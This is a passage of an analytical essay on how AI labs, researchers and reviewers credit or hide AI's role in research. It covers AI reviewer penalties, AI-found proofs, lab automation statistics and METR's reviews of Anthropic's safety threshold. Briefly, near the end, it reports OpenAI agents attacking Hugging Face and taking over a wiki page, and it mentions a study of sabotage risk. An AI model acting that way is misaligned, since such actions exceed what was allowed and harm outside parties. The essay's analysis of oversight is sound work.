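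Conferences have begun to use AI reviewers. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, attached an AI-generated review to each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers. Leysen and colleagues tested whether a paper's AI-use statement affects the reviews that AI models give it. They made up to nine versions of each of 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, changing only the AI-use statement, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI models.

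Admitting help with writing, code or research advice made no significant difference to the ratings given by any of the six models. Three models gave lower ratings when the statement on AI use said that AI agents had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings fell by 0.48 points for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.11 for a model called Jev. The other three showed no significant penalty. All six gave lower ratings when the statement credited AI with the entire paper.

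Small penalties can change decisions about papers near the acceptance threshold. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference at which a single AI reviewer accepted the best 27.4% of papers. When one accepted paper at a time disclosed work by AI agents, the reviewers that penalised disclosure rejected these papers at a rate 8 to 18 percentage points higher than a second review without the disclosure would have. These figures are a rough guide, because real conferences use several reviewers and the researchers tested only one general wording for each level of AI use.

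Leysen and colleagues conclude that authors who face such a reviewer have an incentive to understate AI's role. The incentive is strongest for research work done by agents, which is the work that matters most for measuring AI R&D automation. Authors can understate AI's role without lying by using vague wording. Most of the 160 real statements the team read described the AI as having "assisted" or "helped", which is compatible with almost any division of labour, though 24 reported that AI had done research work largely on its own.

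### Why researchers say they stay silent

Fear of judgement is only one reason researchers don't declare AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a 2025 survey of 777 researchers in which Yusuf and colleagues identified two possible reasons: researchers decide for themselves that their use is appropriate, and they come to see AI as a normal tool. Mohapatra and Pruthi also cite Fang and Lee, who point to social and personal factors and to how the researcher used the AI.

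The two reasons for not disclosing AI use in Yusuf's survey involve neither a rule that withholds a right nor a hostile audience. A researcher who sees a chatbot as a routine tool, like a spellchecker, sees no reason to disclose it. Respondents may overstate this reason, because it is more comfortable to call their AI use normal than to admit hiding it. In Reif and colleagues' first experiment, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected harsher judgements and said they would be less likely to tell others about the tool.

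About 35% of Akpinar's readers belonged to a group that was enthusiastic about AI and on average disagreed that authors should always disclose its use. One reader argued that forced disclosure could let bias about language models influence editorial decisions. If AI use becomes routine, more researchers may share this group's view. The penalty for admitting AI use could then fade without any rise in disclosure, because fewer people would see a reason to disclose.

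### The lab and its researchers

Companies can suffer a disclosure penalty too. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use. But an AI lab sells AI, so announcing that its agents made a discovery also advertises the agents. Its customers use AI themselves and expect the lab to do so, which should reduce the penalty under both Schilke and Reimann's explanation and Reif's results. None of these experiments tested an AI lab, but Anthropic continues to publicize how much of its code Claude writes, which suggests that the company expects to benefit.

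Researchers inside the lab have different interests from the lab itself, because they take their own reputations to the next job, while the lab depends mainly on the reputation of its products. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* reports three experiments and a field survey comparing people who created something with AI to those who did so with another person. Evaluators saw no reliable difference in the quality of the work, but they thought less of the creators who had used AI.

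Employers cannot remove this concern simply by promoting AI. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes a large technology company that installed an AI coding assistant on every engineer's computer and promoted it throughout the business. After a year, only 41% of the engineers had tried it (Harvard Business Review, 2025). The researchers who studied the company blame fear of looking incompetent. Some engineers may also have found the assistant unhelpful, and avoiding a tool is different from hiding its use, but the company clearly wanted its engineers to use AI more than they wanted to.

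The engineer whose agents found a way to make training 10% cheaper could face the same conflict. Suppose the lab keeps the method secret, so no patent or byline is at stake and r is zero. The lab could still announce that its agents achieved the saving, which would bring publicity worth $1 million. The engineer wants a promotion worth $200,000 to him. He has a 50% chance of getting it if his managers think the idea was his, and a 30% chance if he credits the agents.

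Candour would therefore cost him $40,000 on average. If he claims the idea, he has a 10% chance of being found out, which would cost him $100,000 in lost pay and prospects, or $10,000 on average. So he is $30,000 better off on average if he understates the agents' role. If the lab believes him, it misses out on publicity worth $1 million.

The lab could fix this by paying a $50,000 bonus for documented automation. The engineer would then expect to gain $10,000 by being candid and lose $10,000 by claiming the idea, and the lab would keep $950,000 of the benefit. It could also check the agents' transcripts before deciding on promotions. But rewards for automation can encourage the opposite error. If managers promote the people who automate the most, an engineer may credit agents with his own ideas.

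Engineers write many of a lab's item-level records, such as commit messages and the internal reports from which lawyers draft patents, while executives control its aggregate reports. The disclosure penalty should therefore produce modest claims about AI in item-level records and bold ones in aggregate reports. Human-attribution rules should produce the same pattern, so finding it at a lab would not show which was the cause. A better test would compare how the same engineers describe AI's role in inventions the lab plans to patent and in those it plans to keep secret. Their colleagues would read both descriptions, but only the patents would depend on a human inventor.

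## Mathematics: AI results announced where credit is reserved for people

Mathematicians reserve credit for people, and in 2026 thousands of them signed a declaration restating that principle. That year, AI labs also announced one proof after another and openly said that a model had found them. This suggests that human-attribution rules don't generally make labs hide what their AI does.

### The Leiden Declaration

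In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others met at Leiden University to discuss automation in mathematical research. On 2 June 2026 a working group from the meeting published its recommendations as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello et al., 2026). The Declaration asks mathematicians to add a section to each paper disclosing the automated tools they used. Under the Declaration, human authors are solely responsible for the arguments and citations, and credit belongs to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the Declaration, which had more than 4,400 signatories by the autumn.

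The Declaration is not binding. Like the journals' rules on AI authors, it allows a mathematician to be completely open about using AI and still be named as an author of the paper.

Alper and colleagues argue that credit should stay with people because mathematicians judge one another by results, so each result needs someone who takes credit for it and answers for its errors. They add that models learn from published proofs and often fail to cite them, so crediting a model can hide the people whose ideas it used. They are also wary of press releases that exaggerate the role of automated tools, and they warn policymakers that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. The people who drafted this human-attribution rule therefore worried that labs would claim too much for AI, the reverse of Lemley's worry about patents.

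### Objections to reserving credit for people

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the declaration. He explains why in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, where he imagines an AI that reads the literature, chooses its own problems and produces proofs that a computer can check. No human would then have done anything to take credit or responsibility for. Thomas Hales, another prominent mathematician, objects on the same grounds.

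Michael Harris, who co-wrote the Declaration, reports both objections in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a post on his newsletter Silicon Reckoner. He replies that authorship is a social convention, so mathematicians have to decide politically who counts as an author. Particle physicists have done this for decades. In 1988 a collaboration at Stanford decided that all its physicists would be authors of its physics papers. Harris also thinks an author must intend to be one. He points out that courts spent decades assigning blame for the gas leak at Bhopal, and nobody proposed blaming the tank.

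The Bhopal comparison works better for responsibility than for credit, because the tank made no discovery. Harris's point about convention is stronger, but if a community decides by vote who counts as an author, its bylines are poor evidence of who did the work, which makes automation harder to measure.

Bachman argues in *The Leiden Declaration* that as AI-generated proofs accumulate, the human results they build on will drop out of the citations, even if AI developers do everything right. This is because mathematicians customarily cite the work they rely on directly, but not the earlier work behind it.

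### The unit distance problem

The result that Gowers and Hales both had in mind concerns a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length one, for example, make four such pairs. For large *n*, suitably scaled square grids give many pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero, however small.

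On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. Marcus (2026) quotes the post in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. A disproof needs some fixed δ and arrangements of ever more points that reach *n*^(1+δ) pairs. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, soon improved the result and found an explicit exponent. He is the only author listed on the paper with the improved result.

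OpenAI has since listed five papers by human mathematicians that build on the disproof. Under the citation custom that worries Bachman, a later paper that relies on one of the five need not mention the model, so the AI's part can gradually disappear from the record without anybody hiding it.

Academics who use a lab's released model face a different choice, because they have no model to sell. Suppose two computer scientists ask such a model for a faster way to find the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network. The model supplies the main ideas, and the researchers check the proof and write it up.

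Academics could say all this in the paper and still put their names on it. But they build careers on credit for ideas, so being open about this could hurt them more than the announcement in May hurt OpenAI.

### Who signs an AI's proof

OpenAI signed the unit distance disproof as a company, so a paper that merged it with Sawin's would list Sawin and OpenAI as authors, as Computational Complexity points out. Anthropic's model Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. Levent Alpöge posted it on X, where no journal's authorship rules apply, according to a reader's comment on Silicon Reckoner. Academics who follow the Leiden Declaration sign as individuals and disclose in the text that they used a model.

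OpenAI defended its practice around 1 August 2026, when it published ten more results from an unreleased model. Its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the AI's contribution and human intellectual work. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. One of the Declaration's authors complained privately to Harris that this was a "very clever" way to take all the responsibility and none of the credit.

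This position conflicts with the ACM's authorship rules, which Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes. Under these rules, every author must be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution, and a group cannot sign collectively. Harris concludes that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish any of the ten papers in an ACM journal. But its staff might not qualify, because OpenAI had already announced that its model generated the arguments.

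Premise 2, that a true account would endanger the benefit, holds here for actual lab work. But OpenAI published the results on its own website, where the ACM's rules do not apply, and did not understate the AI's role. Alper and colleagues want mathematicians to insist on peer-reviewed publication, which would make self-publishing a less attractive way around such rules.

Bylines are also hard to compare. Computational Complexity argues that OpenAI should be an author when it uses an internal model, but that the model becomes a tool once it is released. An outside researcher who then solved an open problem with a single prompt would have to disclose the model's role but could be the sole author. Releasing a model could therefore change the byline from corporate to human even if the amount of automation stayed the same. A count of corporate bylines would miss most of the AI-generated mathematics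 done outside the labs.

### How many mathematicians disclose AI use

The text of the papers is more informative. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened all 152 papers posted online in classical analysis and representation theory between 14 and 18 September and sorted them by hand.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
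| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

Mathematicians disclosed some use of AI in 61 papers, or 40%, and in 53 of those they said it had helped with the mathematics. By contrast, the machine-learning authors whom Mohapatra and Pruthi studied mostly declared help with their writing.

De Bie thinks the true level of AI use is higher, but his table still gives a minimum disclosure rate. If all 85 papers without a statement had used AI for their mathematics, and the other authors told the truth, then 53 of 138 such papers disclosed it, or 38%. For journal papers with signs of AI text, He and Bu estimated about one declaration for every 40. The gap is very large, although the two figures measure different uses of AI and De Bie covered only one week, just after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement had drawn mathematicians' attention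 to the subject.

The disclosures vary in quality. Some authors told De Bie that they refuse to name the model they used, while Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, lists the model and each task he gave it, down to reminding him of words he could define but not recall.

### Why candour pays

Under the incentive condition, if r·B exceeds c·L + A, a lab gains by understating how much of its research is automated. The benefit B is small for a theorem because US law does not allow patents on mathematical truths, and copyright covers the wording of a proof but not the theorem. The remaining benefits are bylines and prizes, which matter far more to a mathematician than to a company.

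Readers can also check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. OpenAI released each of its ten proofs with a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, but readers take much less on trust than they would with an ordinary scientific paper. The disclosure penalty should therefore be small.

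The publicity value A is large because solving a famous problem is excellent advertising for the model. Suppose that journal publication is worth $50,000 to a lab, that the lab is certain to lose it by being candid, and that the announcement brings publicity worth $5 million. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 before the lab gained by understating the AI's role. In the earlier patent example, where an engineer gave agents a one-line goal, r·B was $16 million and A was only $0.2 million.

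Commercial interest explains why labs disclose AI's help better than it explains why some academics do. These academics have no model to sell and may lose esteem by admitting that an AI had the ideas. They probably disclose its help partly out of professional honesty. They may also do so because anyone can ask a released model the same question, and they would look foolish for claiming a proof as their own if the model produced the same one.

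### Claiming too much for the AI

When publicity is worth so much, a lab can gain by exaggerating. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Olson (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had in fact found existing answers on the internet, and the post soon disappeared.

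OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 were real, but its first announcement said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that this was wrong for two of the most exciting results. The proof about packing balls in high-dimensional space depended on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. A proof in group theory combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI corrected the wording. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had also not disclosed how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve, so readers could not tell from the announcement whether the ten successes came from 12 attempts or 1,000.

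These errors inflated the AI's contribution relative to that of earlier mathematicians. Nobody in these disputes showed that OpenAI had credited the model with work done by its own staff, and measuring automation inside a lab depends on how work is divided between staff and the model. The distinction is harder to draw for the Navier–Stokes proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and about whether researchers can safely use labs' tools on unfinished discoveries.

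Three days after that announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a joint statement, which Tao introduces in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems but object to companies using those problems as benchmarks. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026) summarises their argument that solving a problem is a proxy for understanding, and that rushed announcements leave no time to cite earlier work or identify what is new. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb.

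Nguyen may be right about understanding, but the problem the medallists raise with benchmarks also limits what outsiders can learn. Labs choose famous problems because solving them impresses people. The proofs are good evidence of what a model can do at its best, but they reveal little about how much of a lab's daily research it does.

### Training methods are different

Labs' announcements of AI results in mathematics disprove the broad claim that labs conceal AI's work wherever a community reserves credit for people. They do not test the narrower claim about patents on a lab's own research, because a training method lacks the features that make it easy for a lab to be open about AI's role in proving a theorem.

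A practical method can be patentable even when the mathematics behind it is not, so a lab that is candid about how a method originated can lose a valuable patent. The imagined network algorithm is close to the boundary between the two. If its authors sought a patent on a commercial use of it, a rival could challenge the patent by quoting their statement that a model had supplied the main ideas.

Outsiders also cannot check a training method the way they check a proof. To confirm that a rule for skipping examples makes training 10% cheaper, they would have to train models with and without it, ideally on the lab's data. And a lab that published the rule to advertise its agents would give it to competitors.

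In mathematics, labs already announce results before publishing their methods. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Jim Portegies, who led the work on the Declaration, blames commercial interest for such secrecy. A lab can still boast that its agents improved its training without explaining how, but readers then have to trust its account of both the improvement and the agents' role.

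## What AI labs report about automating their own research

Outsiders mostly have to trust a lab's account of how it improves its models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published long accounts reporting that AI was doing a large and growing share of this work. But Anthropic also credited an important advance to its human researchers while keeping the details secret. Outside evaluators later concluded that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating.

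### Anthropic's figures

The 80% figure for Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It counts lines merged into production code that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The company considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. But the figure measures only who wrote the code, so Claude gets credit whether an engineer specifies an algorithm in detail or just asks for a faster program.

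In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, nevertheless calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

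That assumption matters a lot. Suppose an engineer spends half her time coding and half on work that AI cannot speed up, and every project needs the same mix of the two. If coding took no time, she could finish twice as many projects and merge twice as much code. To merge eight times as much, she would have to put more code into each project or take on projects she would previously have skipped.

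Anthropic's staff do take on such projects. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. A commenter on Kwa's note reported a similar effect on their own team, which could test more product ideas with AI but found good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a new model then in internal use, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic suspects that the real gain was somewhat smaller, partly because earlier METR research found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. *My picture of the present in AI*, written by an outsider before Mythos Preview was announced, gave a much lower estimate of about 1.6 times for the speed-up in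 research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

People can also give very different answers depending on whether a survey asks about speed or value, as METR (2026) explains in a survey of 349 technical workers. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken her far longer by hand. If she would never have built the dashboard without AI, it may not be worth much to her despite the time saved.

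### OpenAI's and Google's figures

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of agents running for each eight-hour human day. Agents often run in parallel, and some start other agents. The figure does not show that agents did three quarters of the research, because it rises even when a researcher leaves three agents searching overnight and they find nothing.

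OpenAI also reported what its researchers' AI use would cost at the prices it charges customers. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure how much AI the company uses. Experiments per researcher, which come closer to measuring output, reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown.

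OpenAI's data on individual tasks give a better idea of how far agents can work alone. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI does not separate minor corrections from interventions that supplied the crucial idea, so the figure does not show who deserves credit for a result.

Google's 50% figure for new code covers the whole company, so it is weak evidence about research at Google DeepMind. The AlphaEvolve announcement is more specific about what the agent contributed to chip design and model training, but it describes only successes. METR (2026) notes that reports of AI's contributions to research tend to have this bias, and that the contributions are difficult to compare with human effort.

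### Who had the ideas

The labs have published much less about where research ideas come from. OpenAI sorted its agents' text by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. That is weak evidence that people do the planning, because an agent can propose a valuable idea in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to test it.

OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But an engineer who picked the best of ten methods suggested by an agent would be making an important decision and still might not count as having conceived the method under US patent law.

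Anthropic tested its agents on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A solution scored 0% if the strong model only matched its weak supervisor and 100% if it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. Their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

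In another test, Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For the best model from November 2025, the figure was 51%. Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and Claude rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

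One employee quoted in Anthropic's essay says that "humans have ideas" and that models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. Anthropic's own summary of its engineering work describes a smaller role for people: "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method." A competitor challenging an Anthropic patent could quote that sentence in court, because someone who supplies only a general goal has not conceived an invention. Anthropic published it anyway, which suggests that patents had little influence on how it described its research as a whole.

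### The gains behind Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave people much more credit in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks into a single index. It found that the index had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when it started the recent period. Its safety policy had a threshold for AI that doubled the pace of progress, so the company had to decide whether AI had caused the speedup.

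Anthropic concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The people involved confirmed in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were "research-sensitive". It gave outside reviewers more detail.

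The people Anthropic interviewed had an interest in the answer, because it gave them the credit. Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model reliably carried out an approach that a person specified. In others, after Anthropic reconstructed the full sequence of events, it could no longer clearly say who deserved the credit.

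Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the claims in AI's favour could bias its findings, because such checks can reduce the credit given to AI but cannot increase it. If a researcher had forgotten that a model suggested the key step, nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

Even so, Anthropic was probably right to credit people with most of these gains. Mythos Preview could not have contributed to the advances used to build it, and the earlier models were much weaker. METR, which later had extensive access to the company's data, also judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. The system card is therefore a poor example of a lab understating AI's role, but it shows how little outsiders can check when a lab credits people with secret work.

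### METR's reviews

METR has found clearer problems in Anthropic's risk reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

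METR found that Anthropic's summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a negative. The error made AI look slightly less capable, but one answer is too little evidence to suggest a motive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests of the model.

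Anthropic's next risk report, in August, came closer to the threshold. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

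METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

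Anthropic's public statement is the best documented case of a lab understating its automation. The statement was consistent with the central estimate, so it was not false, but Anthropic misled readers by leaving out that the estimate was almost two and that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

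METR estimated a figure of 1.9 from the benchmark index alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that leaves out some important uncertainties. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

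METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but outsiders cannot examine its reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### How a safety threshold rewards crediting people

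*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. A lab whose progress has doubled can therefore stay below the threshold if it attributes enough of the gain to people. The threshold resembles a human-attribution rule in that the outcome depends on who did the work.

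A threshold lowers A in the incentive condition, r·B > c·L + A. As an invented example, suppose that announcing a large speed-up brings a lab $20 million of publicity but adds 30 percentage points to the chance that it must adopt safeguards costing $100 million. A is then $20 million minus $30 million, or −$10 million. Even if no patent or copyright is at stake, the lab gains by understating its automation as long as the expected cost of being found out is below $10 million.

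A lab can also stay below the threshold without saying anything false, because the result depends on debatable assumptions about how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. The estimates that Anthropic and METR reported in 2026 show how much the two speedups can differ.

| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Staff's estimate of their own output | Estimate of the company's overall pace |
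|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | About 4 times | Below 2 times |
| August | Anthropic, quoted by Brinsa | Not given here | Faster, but not yet 2 times |
| November | METR | About 12 times, in informal polls | About 2 times |

In April Anthropic estimated that its staff would need to become about ten times more productive than they already were for AI to double overall progress. That would make them roughly 40 times as productive as they would be without AI.

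Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gets a much lower figure. She reasons that progress also comes from larger training runs, so for AI to double overall progress through better algorithms alone, researchers would have to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. They also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally and computing power stays the same, labour must grow by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers would use up the easiest ideas sooner.

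The choice between these estimates can determine whether a lab has crossed its threshold. Suppose overall progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' productivity. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, the 12-fold gain that staff reported in October would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. If it takes a tenfold gain, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. A lab that wanted to avoid its threshold could adopt the 40-fold estimate in good faith, since nobody knows which estimate is right.

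Anthropic's later behaviour counts against the idea that it was determined to avoid its threshold. It voluntarily gave METR access. In a securities filing that same week, ahead of its planned share sale, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic based that announcement on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows this, and a lab that wanted to delay safeguards would have had little reason to declare early that it had met the threshold. But the wording also meant that Anthropic did not have to concede that it had already crossed the threshold in the summer, as METR considered plausible, or by early November, as Cotra believed.

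### Secrecy, public alarm and publicity

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He made the same commercial argument in a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press.

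Anthropic's redactions fit this explanation well. The company let METR publish its conclusion that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main cause, but removed much of the evidence about how this had happened. A lab that mainly wanted to look less automated would have had more reason to object to the conclusion than to the evidence. Anthropic had also redacted commercially sensitive information from a February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, a subject that doesn't affect any patent or byline.

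Commercial secrecy can still hide AI's role from outsiders, even if the lab does not want to hide it. To explain why AI caused most of a speed-up, METR might have to describe the methods that AI improved, which are what Anthropic most wants to protect from competitors.

Labs may also keep quiet to avoid alarming the public or inviting regulation. OpenAI's behaviour in September suggests that this motive affects some subjects more than others. Fortune (2026) reports that the company published its automation figures after its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, and it openly discussed that attack. Automation was likely to be an alarming subject at that time. But at about the same time, evidence emerged that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki page.

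Both labs also have reasons to make their automation look impressive. Fast progress appeals to investors and recruits, and the figures support the labs' policy proposals. OpenAI wants the law to require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Anthropic wants governments and companies to develop ways to verify a slowdown, and the case for this is stronger if AI research is accelerating quickly. These motives don't make the figures wrong, but they help explain why labs prefer striking measures such as lines of code and agent-workdays.

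Investors can also make a lab more careful. US law makes a company liable for materially misleading statements or omissions in a share-sale filing. Anthropic therefore faced a higher expected cost of discovery (c·L) for understating its automation in that filing than in an essay. This could explain why the company was more direct with investors in November than it had been with the public in August, though its research may also have accelerated in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in another system card in late September.

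### Whether a human-attribution rule explains any of these cases

A human-attribution rule is not the best explanation for any of these reports. The strongest candidate is the Mythos Preview system card, because Anthropic credited people with specific advances that it might have wanted to patent. But Anthropic kept those advances secret, and trade secret law does not require a human inventor. The safety threshold is a more direct reason for crediting people, since Anthropic made the attribution to decide whether AI had doubled the pace of progress.

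Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude's share of its code as more than 80% in June, but only as a "large majority" in its August risk report. Copyright seems a weak explanation for the change, although the vaguer wording gives a potential defendant less to quote. Anthropic had published the June figure after the Claude Code leak, when it already had good reason to worry about its copyright, and anyone could still find that figure in August.

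The absence of a clear case is weaker evidence than it may seem. Patent and copyright rules should mainly affect records of individual inventions and works, and almost all the data in these reports is aggregate. If an Anthropic engineer overstated his part in one invention, neither the company's benchmark index nor a staff poll would reveal it.

Later evidence could help separate the motives. Now that Anthropic has declared its threshold met, it has less reason to credit people to stay below it. If its next system cards attribute far more of the gains to AI, but the way it does research hasn't changed comparably, the threshold probably influenced the earlier cards. If Anthropic continues to credit people mainly for work that it also patents, a human-attribution rule becomes a more likely explanation.

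Patent applications could also provide evidence about Mythos Preview. Applications are usually published after 18 months, so anything Anthropic filed by April 2026 should generally be public by October 2027. An application covering the advances Anthropic credited to people would show that patents were at stake when it made the attribution. It would not show that the attribution was false; that would require the researchers' records from before the interviews.

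The commercial explanation for the redactions should also become testable over time, because Anthropic loses little by describing a method its competitors already know. If the company then publishes the method and AI's part in developing it, commercial secrecy would be enough to explain the earlier silence. But if it publishes only the method and still refuses to say who or what came up with it, it must have had another reason.

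## Seeing automation from outside: what credit records miss and what labs could be required to report

Outsiders can begin checking a lab's account of its own automation by looking at its public patents, papers and code commits. These record who was credited, so counting them measures automation only if the people who filled them in were candid. Premise 5 (that outsiders rely on the records that understatement distorts) matters most if such counts are badly misleading and outsiders have nothing better.

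### How candour distorts a count

Suppose people sometimes leave AI out of a record but never credit it with work it didn't do. Then

observed share = true share × disclosure rate

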